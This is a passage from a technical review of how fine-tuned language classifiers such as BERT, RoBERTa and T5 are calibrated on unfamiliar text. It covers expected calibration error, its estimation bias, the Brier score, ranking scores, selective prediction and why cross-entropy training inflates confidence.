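"Unchanged confidence" can also have a second meaning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider models whose right answers have a mean confidence of $\mu_1$ and whose wrong answers have a mean confidence of $\mu_0$, whatever their accuracy. A less accurate model has more answers in the second group, which normally has the lower confidence, so its overall mean confidence is a little lower too. If every bin is overconfident,

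$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - A\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0).$$

Each point of lost accuracy now adds $1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ points to calibration error, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the model's mean confidence on right and wrong answers. If these means are 0.90 and 0.78, the increase is 0.88 points. It would be small only if mean confidence were much higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

### Mean confidence in published results

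Many papers report accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. The bound implies that mean confidence must lie within one ECE of the accuracy. This also holds for figures averaged over several fine-tuning runs. The table applies the bound to Desai and Durrett's results. For BERT on HellaSWAG, the lower limit is 25% because confidence cannot be lower with four choices.

| Fine-tuning → new data | Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mean confidence in-domain (%) | Mean confidence out-of-domain (%) |
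|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 27.5 | 83.6 to 85.7 | 48.3 to 65.9 |
| | ESIM | 27.4 | 87.0 to 89.7 | 48.1 to 73.7 |
| | BERT | 16.5 | 87.5 to 92.6 | 66.5 to 80.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 12.4 | 89.3 to 93.2 | 75.2 to 82.4 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | BERT | 2.6 | 87.6 to 93.0 | 79.1 to 96.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 4.4 | 88.8 to 93.4 | 77.2 to 96.3 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | BERT | 44.9 | 76.9 to 81.9 | 25.0 to 47.1 |
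| | RoBERTa | 40.8 | 80.7 to 84.2 | 29.8 to 53.6 |

RoBERTa's mean confidence fell by at least 27 points, from at least 80.7% on SWAG to at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG, while its accuracy fell by 41 points. Had confidence not fallen, ECE on HellaSWAG would have been at least 39 points instead of 12. But confidence apparently didn't fall far enough to match accuracy. The bounds alone don't rule out underconfidence, but the correction that worked best on HellaSWAG in Desai and Durrett's experiments made the probabilities less extreme, which suggests overconfidence.

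On the development half of HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's accuracy was 59.0% and its ECE was 5.7 points, so its mean confidence was at least 53.3%. If the same models produced both sets of figures, their mean confidence was either lower on the harder half or about 53.5% on both. In the second case, they would have been overconfident by 12 points on the harder half and underconfident by about 5 on the development half.

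The fall in accuracy cannot fully explain the calibration error on TwitterPPDB. RoBERTa's mean confidence on QQP was at most 93.4%. At that confidence, its 86.7% accuracy on the tweets would have produced a signed gap between confidence and accuracy of at most 6.7 points, but its ECE was 9.6. Either the model was more confident on the tweets than on Quora questions, or it was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. The same is true of BERT. Accuracy and ECE alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

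The bound also shows that ESIM was less confident than RoBERTa on MNLI. Its mean confidence was at most 73.7%, and RoBERTa's was at least 75.2%. ESIM's ECE was higher, at 3.5 times RoBERTa's, because its accuracy was 18 points lower. DA was likewise less confident than BERT. Pretraining brought accuracy closer to confidence on MNLI, but it did not make the classifiers less confident.

In one question-answering study, we can calculate mean confidence rather than only put limits on it. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, studied a BERT-based system that finds passages in Wikipedia and selects a phrase as the answer. They used Natural Questions as the in-domain dataset and three other question sets as new domains. One version of the system chooses the best passage first and then compares ten phrases from it. The other compares 100 phrases from ten passages jointly.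 Their tables omit mean confidence, but we can calculate it from two scores they do report, which average the errors on right and wrong answers in different ways.

| Test questions | Version | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (in-domain) | Passage first | 34.1 | 82 | 48.2 |
| TriviaQA | Passage first | 34.2 | 82 | 48.2 |
| HotpotQA | Passage first | 22.6 | 82 | 59.6 |
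| SQuAD | Passage first | 12.2 | 75 | 62.7 |
| Natural Questions (in-domain) | Joint | 32.9 | 60 | 27.1 |
| TriviaQA | Joint | 33.6 | 59 | 25.4 |
| HotpotQA | Joint | 24.9 | 66 | 41.0 |
| SQuAD | Joint | 12.4 | 54 | 41.7 |

In every row, mean confidence minus accuracy equals ECE to within a point. The systems were therefore overconfident across nearly the whole range, and the bound is almost an equality. On HotpotQA, the version that chooses the passage first lost 11.5 points of accuracy without becoming less confident, and its ECE rose by 11.4 points. The joint version lost only 8 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by 14 because its confidence rose by about 6. On SQuAD, both versions' confidence fell, but by far less than their accuracy.

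### Low error without useful confidence

RoBERTa is right on about 42% of HellaSWAG items. Suppose it kept all its answers but reported a confidence of 42% for each. All the predictions would fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy agree, and ECE would be zero instead of 12 points. But the confidences would be useless for deciding which answers to trust, because they would not rank any answer above another, and a threshold would accept all of them or none.

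Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, replaced the confidences of an image classifier with a constant. They estimated the classifier's accuracy, which was 85%, on 10,000 held-out images and used the estimate as the confidence for 40,000 others. This lowered ECE from 9.4 points to 0.2, whereas temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits by a fitted number, lowered it only to 2.6. Neither method changed the accuracy. The constant's low ECE was misleading, because cross-entropy on the test images rose from 0.65 to 1.45 with the constant but fell to 0.57 with temperature scaling.

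Chidambaram and Ge list Desai and Durrett's paper among several influential ones that report only accuracy and ECE, which together cannot show whether a model gives every prediction the same confidence. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. The reliability diagrams for Desai and Durrett's uncorrected models show predictions spread over many bins, so those models' confidence was certainly not constant.

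After a change of domain, giving every prediction the same confidence produces a low ECE only if the developer knows the new accuracy. A developer who set that confidence to RoBERTa's 82% accuracy on SWAG would get an ECE close to zero there and about 41 points on HellaSWAG. When the constant confidence equals the accuracy on the old domain, the ECE on the new domain equals the size of the change in accuracy. A low out-of-domain ECE is therefore more informative if the developer has not used labels from the new domain, although a classifier that was underconfident on the old domain may still have a low ECE by chance.

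In practice, a correction can come close to assigning every answer the same confidence. When Si and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their question-answering system, its confidences on HotpotQA all fell between 0.1 and 0.5. For the version that chooses the passage first, ECE fell from 59.6 points to 8.4. Yet mean confidence was only about 5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both before and after the correction. The correction made the probabilities much more realistic on average but hardly any more useful for identifying wrong answers.

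At very low accuracy, even a constant cannot bring the error to zero, because confidence with $K$ labels is never below $1/K$. If accuracy is lower than that,

$$\text{ECE} \ge \frac{1}{K} - A.$$

A two-label classifier's confidence in the label it chooses is at least 50%, so if it is right on only 40% of its new inputs, its ECE must be at least 10 points. Accuracy could fall this low if the new dataset applies the labels differently, or if it was built from questions that similar models get wrong. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, no model's accuracy falls below the minimum confidence. The lowest accuracy is ESIM's 32.1% on HellaSWAG, where the minimum confidence is 25% because each question has four possible answers.

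When accuracy is only slightly above the 25% floor, a calibrated model can also give few answers with high confidence. BERT's accuracy on HellaSWAG is 34.5%, so if it were perfectly calibrated there, its confidences would average only 9.5 points above the floor. A confidence of 0.8 is 55 points above it, so at most 9.5/55, or 17%, of the answers could have a confidence of 0.8 or higher. On the WikiHow items, where a BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG is right 28% of the time, the limit would be about 5%. A user who accepts only confident answers from a calibrated model will therefore get very few on such text.

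### Comparing ECE at different accuracies

Because ECE depends on accuracy, comparing it between two models or two domains may not be fair when their accuracies differ.

Anyone who has to act on a classifier's stated probabilities has good reason to compare them with its accuracy on the new domain. If a classifier reports 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time, the user will accept too many wrong answers, whether the text is harder or the model's confidence has risen. A calibrated classifier's confidence would have fallen with its accuracy. A measure that excluded the loss of accuracy would miss this failure, which a test on a new domain is supposed to detect.

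Comparing ECE is not well suited to deciding which model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because ECE also depends on accuracy. Si and colleagues resampled the predictions of an uncorrected system to give accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%. ECE fell as accuracy rose, although only the mixture of right and wrong answers had changed. Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of large language models on five datasets, with some pairs differing in size and others in the amount of reasoning. The greater one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences. These models answered prompts and were not fine-tuned as classifiers, but accuracy enters the ECE calculation in the same way for both.

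To remove the effect of accuracy, Yang and colleagues reweight the more accurate model's predictions. If its accuracy is $a_A$ and the other model's is $a_B$, each of its right answers gets the weight $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong answer gets $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$, which makes the weighted accuracy $a_B$. In the worked example, the same method counts each right in-domain answer 0.72 times and each wrong one twice, which lowers the in-domain accuracy from 78% to 56%. The in-domain ECE then rises from 7 points to 26.7, close to the 29 points on the new text. By this measure, only 2.3 of the 22 added points come from a change in how the classifier distributes confidence among its right and wrong answers.

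Reweighting often changes which model appears better calibrated. Yang and colleagues also compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and in a third test had both models judge the same candidate answers. The model with the lower ordinary ECE still appeared better calibrated under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

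But reweighting cannot replace ordinary ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has an accuracy of 80% and gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7. Reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 60% produces an ECE of about 19 points, although none of its probabilities was wrong. The adjusted figure is the ECE the classifier would have if its right and wrong answers kept their confidences but their proportions changed. It does not show whether a user can rely on the probabilities. Yang and colleagues propose reporting it alongside ordinary ECE, for comparisons between models.

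*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image classifiers, recommends considering accuracy and calibration together. Changing the method of estimating ECE rarely changed the set of models that no other model beat on both measures, even when it changed the ranking by ECE alone.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes that ECE ignores the direction of each bin's error. When a classifier is tested on a new domain, it is therefore worth reporting accuracy, mean confidence and the sign of the gap between them alongside ECE. Suppose three classifiers each have an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 12 points. If the first has a mean confidence of 82%, it is overconfident throughout, and lowering its confidences would help. If the second has a mean confidence of 58%, it is underconfident throughout, and raising them would help.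 If the third has a mean confidence of 70%, it must be overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, so raising or lowering all its confidences together would not remove the error. Detecting confidence that barely varies between answers takes a further measure, such as a ranking score or the Brier score.

All of these figures except mean confidence require labels from the new domain, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the signed gap. Afrin and Shihab turned the lower bound into a statistical test that rejects a set of recalibrated probabilities if their error on the new domain must exceed a chosen tolerance. With 16 labelled items from each domain, the test rejected none of the 2,688 cases they examined. In simulations with a tolerance of 10 points and 1,024 labels per domain, it detected 13% of the cases whose error exceeded the tolerance.

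## Estimation error and the scores reported beside calibration error

A classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on a test set is only an estimate, and it depends on how researchers group the predictions, how many predictions they have and which fine-tuning run produced them. Some reported differences between methods are no larger than the variation these factors cause. ECE also does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so many papers report other scores beside it.

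### Errors that bins hide and errors that they add

Opposite calibration errors in the same bin cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives an example in which a two-label classifier makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all correct. With ten bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where mean confidence is 55.3% and accuracy is 55%, so ECE is 0.3 points. Twenty bins would separate the two groups and raise ECE to 46.5 points.

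Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning never overstates the true calibration error when data are unlimited. When they measured an image classifier's calibration error, they got about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice as much with finer bins.

With limited data, however, sampling noise pushes the estimate up. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin of $n$ predictions, all with confidence $p$. The share of right answers varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. If the deviations are roughly normal, their mean absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations:

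$$E\,\bigl|\text{acc} - p\bigr| \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, this comes to 3.2 points of apparent error, although the true error is zero. For a whole test set of $N$ predictions, with a share $w_m$ of them in bin $m$, the expected ECE is

$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \frac{0.80}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{m} \sqrt{w_m\,p_m(1-p_m)}.$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 5,000 predictions, 70% at confidence 0.98 and 10% each at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Its accuracy is about 91%, and its expected ECE is still 0.6 points. The lowest in-domain error that He and colleagues report on SNLI, 0.67 points on a test set of about this size, is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

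A classifier with about 80% accuracy and more evenly spread confidences would show about 1 point of error. In He and colleagues' comparison, nine of the ten alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning have an ECE between 0.9 and 2.0 points on MNLI, so their ranking on that dataset is uncertain. Averaging over five runs does not remove this bias, because every run has a positive ECE even when the true error is zero.

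The bias matters much less when the true error is large. If a bin is overconfident by 20 points, sampling noise of 3 points lowers the measured gap about as often as it raises it. Noise therefore cannot explain RoBERTa's 12-point error on HellaSWAG.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated predictions with the statistics of ten image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error. With 5,000 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model could still have an estimated error of 2 points. In another simulation, detecting a true error of 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

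These figures are for a version of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap. In this version, each bin adds noise of $p(1-p)/N$ to the average, however few predictions it holds. Nearly empty bins therefore distort the score more than in ordinary ECE, where a bin with five of 5,000 predictions and a gap of 50 points adds only 0.05 points.

### Equal-count bins, smoothing and per-class error

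The papers on fine-tuned encoders mostly use ten bins of equal width. When most confidences are close to 1, one or two of these bins largely determine ECE. An alternative is to sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE estimates from equal-count bins were consistently less biased on realistic models.

Measures with equal-count bins also rank recalibration methods more consistently than those with equal-width bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* compared the rankings as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, and the average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. But where predictions are sparse, an equal-count bin can cover a wide range of confidences, and opposite errors within it can still cancel.

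Other estimators try to reduce the bias directly. One subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise in each bin. Another, which Roelofs and colleagues propose, increases the number of equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The researchers used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. Ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and the new estimator did so for seven. But the new estimator assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and their argument for this excludes domain shift, so the assumption needs checking on text from another source.

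Smooth ECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, does without bins. As *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) explains, it estimates the accuracy at a confidence $t$ by kernel smoothing, a weighted average over the predictions:

$$\hat{\mu}(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, \hat{p}_i)\,c_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, \hat{p}_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bell-shaped weight $K_\sigma$ is largest for confidences near $t$. This removes the sudden change at a bin's edge, but the width $\sigma$ still determines how much averaging takes place. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose it on theoretical grounds, while *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of large language models, fixes it at 0.05. Chidambaram and Ge note that the smoothed diagrams do not include sharpness, which concerns how informative the confidences are.

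All these versions can use either the predicted label's probability alone or the probability of every label. Suppose a paraphrase classifier always has a confidence of 0.8 and predicts each label equally often. It is right 70% of the time when it predicts "paraphrase" and 90% of the time when it predicts "not a paraphrase". Its ordinary ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is 80%, but the error is 10 points when computed separately for each label and then averaged. Someone who uses the classifier to find paraphrases would need the per-label figure.

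The definition of a per-class measure varies between papers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* defines "static calibration error" as an average over labels, but *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that widely used code computes a class-aggregated error instead. In the paraphrase example, pooling the two labels' probabilities gives an error of zero.

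### Differences between laboratories and fine-tuning runs

He and colleagues repeated Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa experiments, again averaging five runs.

| Test data | Desai and Durrett, ECE | He and colleagues, ECE (standard deviation) | Accuracy in the two studies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.93 | 2.21 (0.12) | 91.23, 91.89 |
| MNLI | 3.62 | 4.06 (0.20) | 78.79, 79.87 |
| QQP | 2.33 | 2.44 (0.10) | 91.11, 91.26 |
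| TwitterPPDB | 9.55 | 10.09 (0.49) | 86.72, 86.15 |
| SWAG | 1.76 | 1.38 (0.25) | 82.45, 83.98 |
| HellaSWAG | 11.93 | 8.80 (0.65) | 41.68, 42.99 |

Five of the six results agree to within about half a point, but on HellaSWAG the rerun's ECE is 3.1 points lower. If Desai and Durrett's runs varied as much as He and colleagues' did, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of only about 0.4 points. Random starts therefore probably don't explain the gap, and a difference in training settings is more plausible. The rerun's higher accuracy could account for about 1.3 of the 3.1 points.

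Some published gains are smaller than this difference between laboratories. Bayesian attention belief networks, which treat a model's attention weights as random, have an ECE of 9.7 points on HellaSWAG. That is 2.2 points better than Desai and Durrett's baseline but 0.9 points worse than the rerun. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights gives an ECE of 8.2 points, which is better than the rerun by less than one standard deviation. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, lowers ECE to 1.9 points, an improvement too large for the choice of baseline to explain.

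A method can also vary more between runs than the baseline does. Mixup's average ECE on MNLI is 1.4 points, but its standard deviation is 1.7, so a developer who trains one model cannot count on getting the average. These standard deviations don't include the variation that comes from the choice of test items. With 5,021 items and an accuracy of 43%, accuracy has a standard error of 0.7 points, and an overconfident model's ECE varies by a similar amount. This variation partly cancels when two methods are compared on the same items.

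### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss is the cross-entropy loss from fine-tuning, computed on test data. Confident errors increase it sharply. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of at least 3.0, because the correct label has a probability of at most 0.05. At a confidence of 0.999, the loss is at least 6.9. A few faulty labels can therefore dominate the log loss of a very confident classifier, which is a particular concern on TwitterPPDB.

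The Brier score here is the mean of $(\hat{p}_i - c_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each squared error is at most 1, so no single prediction can affect the score so much. Another version adds the squared errors for all labels and ranges from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Both log loss and the Brier score are proper scores, which means that a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If answers with confidence $p$ are right with probability $q$, their expected squared error is

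$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Averaging over groups of predictions that share a confidence splits the Brier score into three parts. With $p_m$ for a group's confidence, $a_m$ for its accuracy and $A$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(p_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m(a_m-A)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{A(1-A)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

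Reliability measures calibration error with squared gaps, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is largest at 50%. If confidences vary within a bin, the three parts no longer combine to give exactly the Brier score.

The table applies the split to the worked example, in which 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 40 have 0.70. On the training domain, 90% of the 0.95 group and 60% of the 0.70 group are right. On the new domain, these fall to 70% and 35%. The last two rows keep the new-domain predictions but change their confidences. The final row requires at least three labels, because one of its confidences is below one half.

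| Domain and confidences | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain, 0.95 and 0.70 | 7 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.172 | 0.156 |
| New domain, 0.95 and 0.70 | 29 | 0.087 | 0.029 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| New domain, always 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| New domain, 0.70 and 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.246 | 0.217 |

A constant confidence equal to accuracy has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. This score is better than the original classifier's on the new domain, even though the constant gives no information about which answers to trust. The last row has a better Brier score than the constant, but ECE does not distinguish the two. Reporting resolution separately shows the difference.

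Like ECE, the Brier score is hard to compare between domains because it changes with accuracy. In the example, it rises by 0.148. The reliability term adds 0.081 and the uncertainty term adds 0.075, while slightly better resolution subtracts 0.008.

### Scores for ranking right answers above wrong ones

Ranking scores depend only on the order of the stated probabilities. The best known is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When the task is to tell right answers from wrong ones, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Perfect separation gives 1, and a constant confidence gives 0.5. In the worked example, AUROC falls from 0.71 on the training domain to 0.67 on the new one. It stays at 0.67 if the two confidences change to 0.70 and 0.35, because their order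 is the same.

Xiao and colleagues use the reversed pair proportion instead. It counts the pairs in which a wrong answer has a higher confidence than a right one and divides by the square of the number of predictions:

$$\text{RPP} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{p}_i < \hat{p}_j,\; i \text{ right},\; j \text{ wrong}\bigr].$$

Lower scores are better but can mislead. A classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence gets a perfect score of zero, because it never reverses a pair. The score also depends on accuracy $A$, because only a share $A(1-A)$ of all pairs can count as reversed. Dividing by $A(1-A)$ removes this dependence and, if there are no ties, gives $1 - \text{AUROC}$.

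The second property matters for Xiao and colleagues' comparison of encoders, in which ELECTRA was the most accurate and did best on this score. When accuracy is above 50%, a model with fewer errors has fewer pairs that could be reversed, so part of ELECTRA's advantage on this score may come from its accuracy.

The false alarm rate at 95% recall is measured at a single threshold, chosen to meet a demanding recall target. In one version, the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the right answers, and the score is the share of wrong answers that are also accepted. Another version treats wrong answers as the class to find, so researchers need to specify which version they use. In the worked example, accepting only the more confident group keeps 69% of the right answers on the training domain and 75% on the new one. Reaching 95% therefore requires accepting every answer, which gives a false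 alarm rate of 100% in both domains.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining inputs to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the worked example answers 60% of inputs on both domains. Its risk is 10% on the training domain and 30% on the new one, although its stated confidence of 0.95 implies 5%. No threshold can bring the risk on the new domain down to 10%, because even the more confident group is wrong 30% of the time. Lowering that group's confidence to 0.70 would show users the risk but would not reduce it.

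Any adjustment that strictly preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. In Afrin and Shihab's tests of language-model graders, temperature scaling fitted on one domain and applied to another lowered average ECE from 39 to 28 points and the Brier score by 0.147, but AUROC stayed at 0.61. These graders are not fine-tuned classifiers, but each produces a single score, so the effect of recalibration on ranking is easy to isolate.

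For a classifier with more than two labels, the same correction can reorder some answers, because confidence depends on all the logits.

The graders' AUROC also changed by 0.117 on average between domains. But each test domain had only 24 items, and sampling noise alone could produce changes of about that size, so this is weak evidence that the ranking changed.

Recalibration can change which answers pass a fixed threshold even when the order of the answers stays the same. Afrin and Shihab accepted a grader's judgement only if its score was at least 0.5. They then applied Platt scaling, which adjusts the slope and offset of the scores on the log-odds scale, and fitted it on all domains except the one under test. Many scores fell below 0.5, coverage dropped from 74% to 37%, and the expected cost of the decisions rose. A developer who recalibrates a classifier therefore also needs to reconsider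 its threshold, preferably with labelled examples from the new domain.

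## Why fine-tuning produces overconfidence on unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning can keep raising a classifier's confidence long after its accuracy has levelled off. This happens because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, even on examples the model already classifies correctly. It is less clear why the added confidence carries over to text from other domains, where the classifier makes more mistakes. Researchers have attributed this to overfitting to the training examples, forgetting of what the model learned in pretraining, and reliance on shortcuts such as keywords.

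### Logit growth under cross-entropy

Suppose that further training multiplies all the logits by a factor $s$ and changes nothing else. The predicted labels stay the same. For an example whose correct label is $y$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\bigl(-\log p_y\bigr) = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y,$$

where $z_k$ are the original logits and $p_k$ the probabilities at scale $s$. The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If the classifier is right, $z_y$ is the largest logit and the rate is negative, so a larger $s$ always lowers the loss. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first label correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14 and tripling them to 0.05, while confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.87 and 0.95. If the third label is the correct one, the same changes raise the loss from 2.41 to 4.14 and 6.05.

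Misclassified training examples therefore limit how large the logits grow. With two labels, the logit scale that minimises the loss makes average confidence equal average accuracy on the training data, where both averages give more weight to examples with a larger gap between their logits. If the classifier gets every training example right, a larger scale always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing confidence towards 1. If confidence stays the same on new text, each percentage point of accuracy lost there adds a percentage point of overconfidence.

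Fine-tuning usually stops well before this limit. RoBERTa's calibration error on SNLI was only about 2 points after three epochs on more than half a million examples.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, traced part of the growth to the task head. Leaving aside a constant, the logit for label $k$ is

$$z_k = \|v_k\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\cos\tau_k,$$

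where $v_k$ is the head's weight vector for that label, $\phi(x)$ is the encoder's vector for the input, and $\tau_k$ is the angle between them. Training first turns the vectors so that the cosine is positive for the correct label and negative for the others. After that, longer weight vectors reduce the loss. On RTE, an entailment dataset, the head's weights and the logits grew throughout training.

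The head's weights grew under ordinary fine-tuning and under LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. They grew most under linear probing, which trains only the head. Tomihari and Sato explain that in linear probing the head alone has to separate the labels and usually cannot classify every training example correctly, so the loss keeps increasing its weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, the encoder can also adapt, and the loss almost stops increasing the head's weights once the model fits the training set.

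### Confidence and accuracy during training

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) measured this process in the most detail, in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and T5-base, which produces its answers as text, on sentiment, inference, news and topic classification. The models classified each text by filling a gap in a template, such as "It was ___" with "good" or "bad". This method adds no new head, so the overconfidence cannot come from a randomly initialised one.

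They recorded mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers and distinguished two states of training. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy hardly changes while confidence continues to rise, so ECE increases. Confidence in wrong answers rises in both states, even when ECE is falling.

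The same pattern appeared when they varied other aspects of training:

- **Training examples.** They used from zero to 1,024 examples per label, and up to 8,192 on MNLI. RoBERTa's confidence rose steadily with more data, while T5's first fell. Sharp changes in ECE occurred where accuracy and confidence grew at different rates.
- **Trainable parameters.** Enlarging adapters, which are small modules inserted into a frozen model, barely changed accuracy but raised confidence and ECE. Adding trainable vectors to the input (soft prompts) raised accuracy and confidence at similar rates, so ECE fell.
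- **Model size.** Larger T5 models, up to 3 billion parameters, had lower ECE on SST-2 film reviews and on MNLI, where they were also more accurate. On Yahoo's ten-topic task, accuracy levelled off and ECE rose.
- **Pretraining.** Compared with randomly initialised models and simpler classifiers, pretraining reduced ECE on SST-2 and AG News but made little difference on MNLI and Yahoo. It raised confidence in wrong answers throughout.

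These tests used text from the training domain, so they don't contradict the out-of-domain benefit of larger encoders on MNLI. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not learn to be calibrated during training, and that a low ECE on familiar text mostly reflects high accuracy and uniformly high confidence.

He and colleagues also tracked confidence outside the training domain. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on QQP, they measured its mean confidence on QQP, on TwitterPPDB and on the unrelated Wikipedia passages from the WikiText collection. Confidence rose on all three during training. It was highest on WikiText from the start and approached 100% there after three epochs.

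That ordering is not general. Chen and colleagues tested their models on sentences from novels and on strings of random words:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Confidence on the same dataset (%) | Confidence on novels (%) | Confidence on random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | SST-2, 2 labels | 98.0 | 93.4 | 84.5 |
| T5 | Yahoo, 10 labels | 82.8 | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2, 2 labels | 98.3 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
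| RoBERTa | Yahoo, 10 labels | 90.2 | 72.2 | 78.5 |

Confidence was much too high on all the unfamiliar text, but always lower than on the training task. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between SST-2 and Yahoo to the difficulty of the training data, although the number of labels also differs. The higher confidence on WikiText might be specific to paraphrase detection. "Not a duplicate" is a natural answer for almost any input that does not contain two similar questions, so a classifier could be very sure of that answer. He and colleagues did not test this.

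Recent work finds a similar pattern in larger models. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that early checkpoints of image classifiers and multiple-choice question-answering models are better calibrated, and that later training adds little accuracy but much calibration error. The change can also be abrupt. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports checks after each of ten epochs of fine-tuning, in which the prediction rejection ratio, a measure of how well confidence ranks better answers above worse ones, fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Choosing when to stop training by accuracy alone can therefore miss a large change in how useful the model's confidence is.

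### Masked words and the forgetting hypothesis

He et al. argue that pretrained RoBERTa is well calibrated and that fine-tuning destroys this calibration. To test the pretrained model, they hid words in a text and had the model predict them, as in pretraining. The model gives a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, so they could calculate ECE in the usual way. The table compares their results with the classification errors from their own RoBERTa runs, in which they fine-tuned only on SNLI, QQP and SWAG.

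| Dataset | Masked-word ECE, 15% hidden | Masked-word ECE, 50% hidden | Classification ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| MNLI | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| QQP | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| TwitterPPDB | 7.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| SWAG | 5.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

With 15% of the words hidden, RoBERTa's calibration error in predicting them was 3.9 points on WikiText, which was part of its pretraining data. The model was about as well calibrated on most of the six task datasets, and hiding half the words increased the error by less than 3 points on each.

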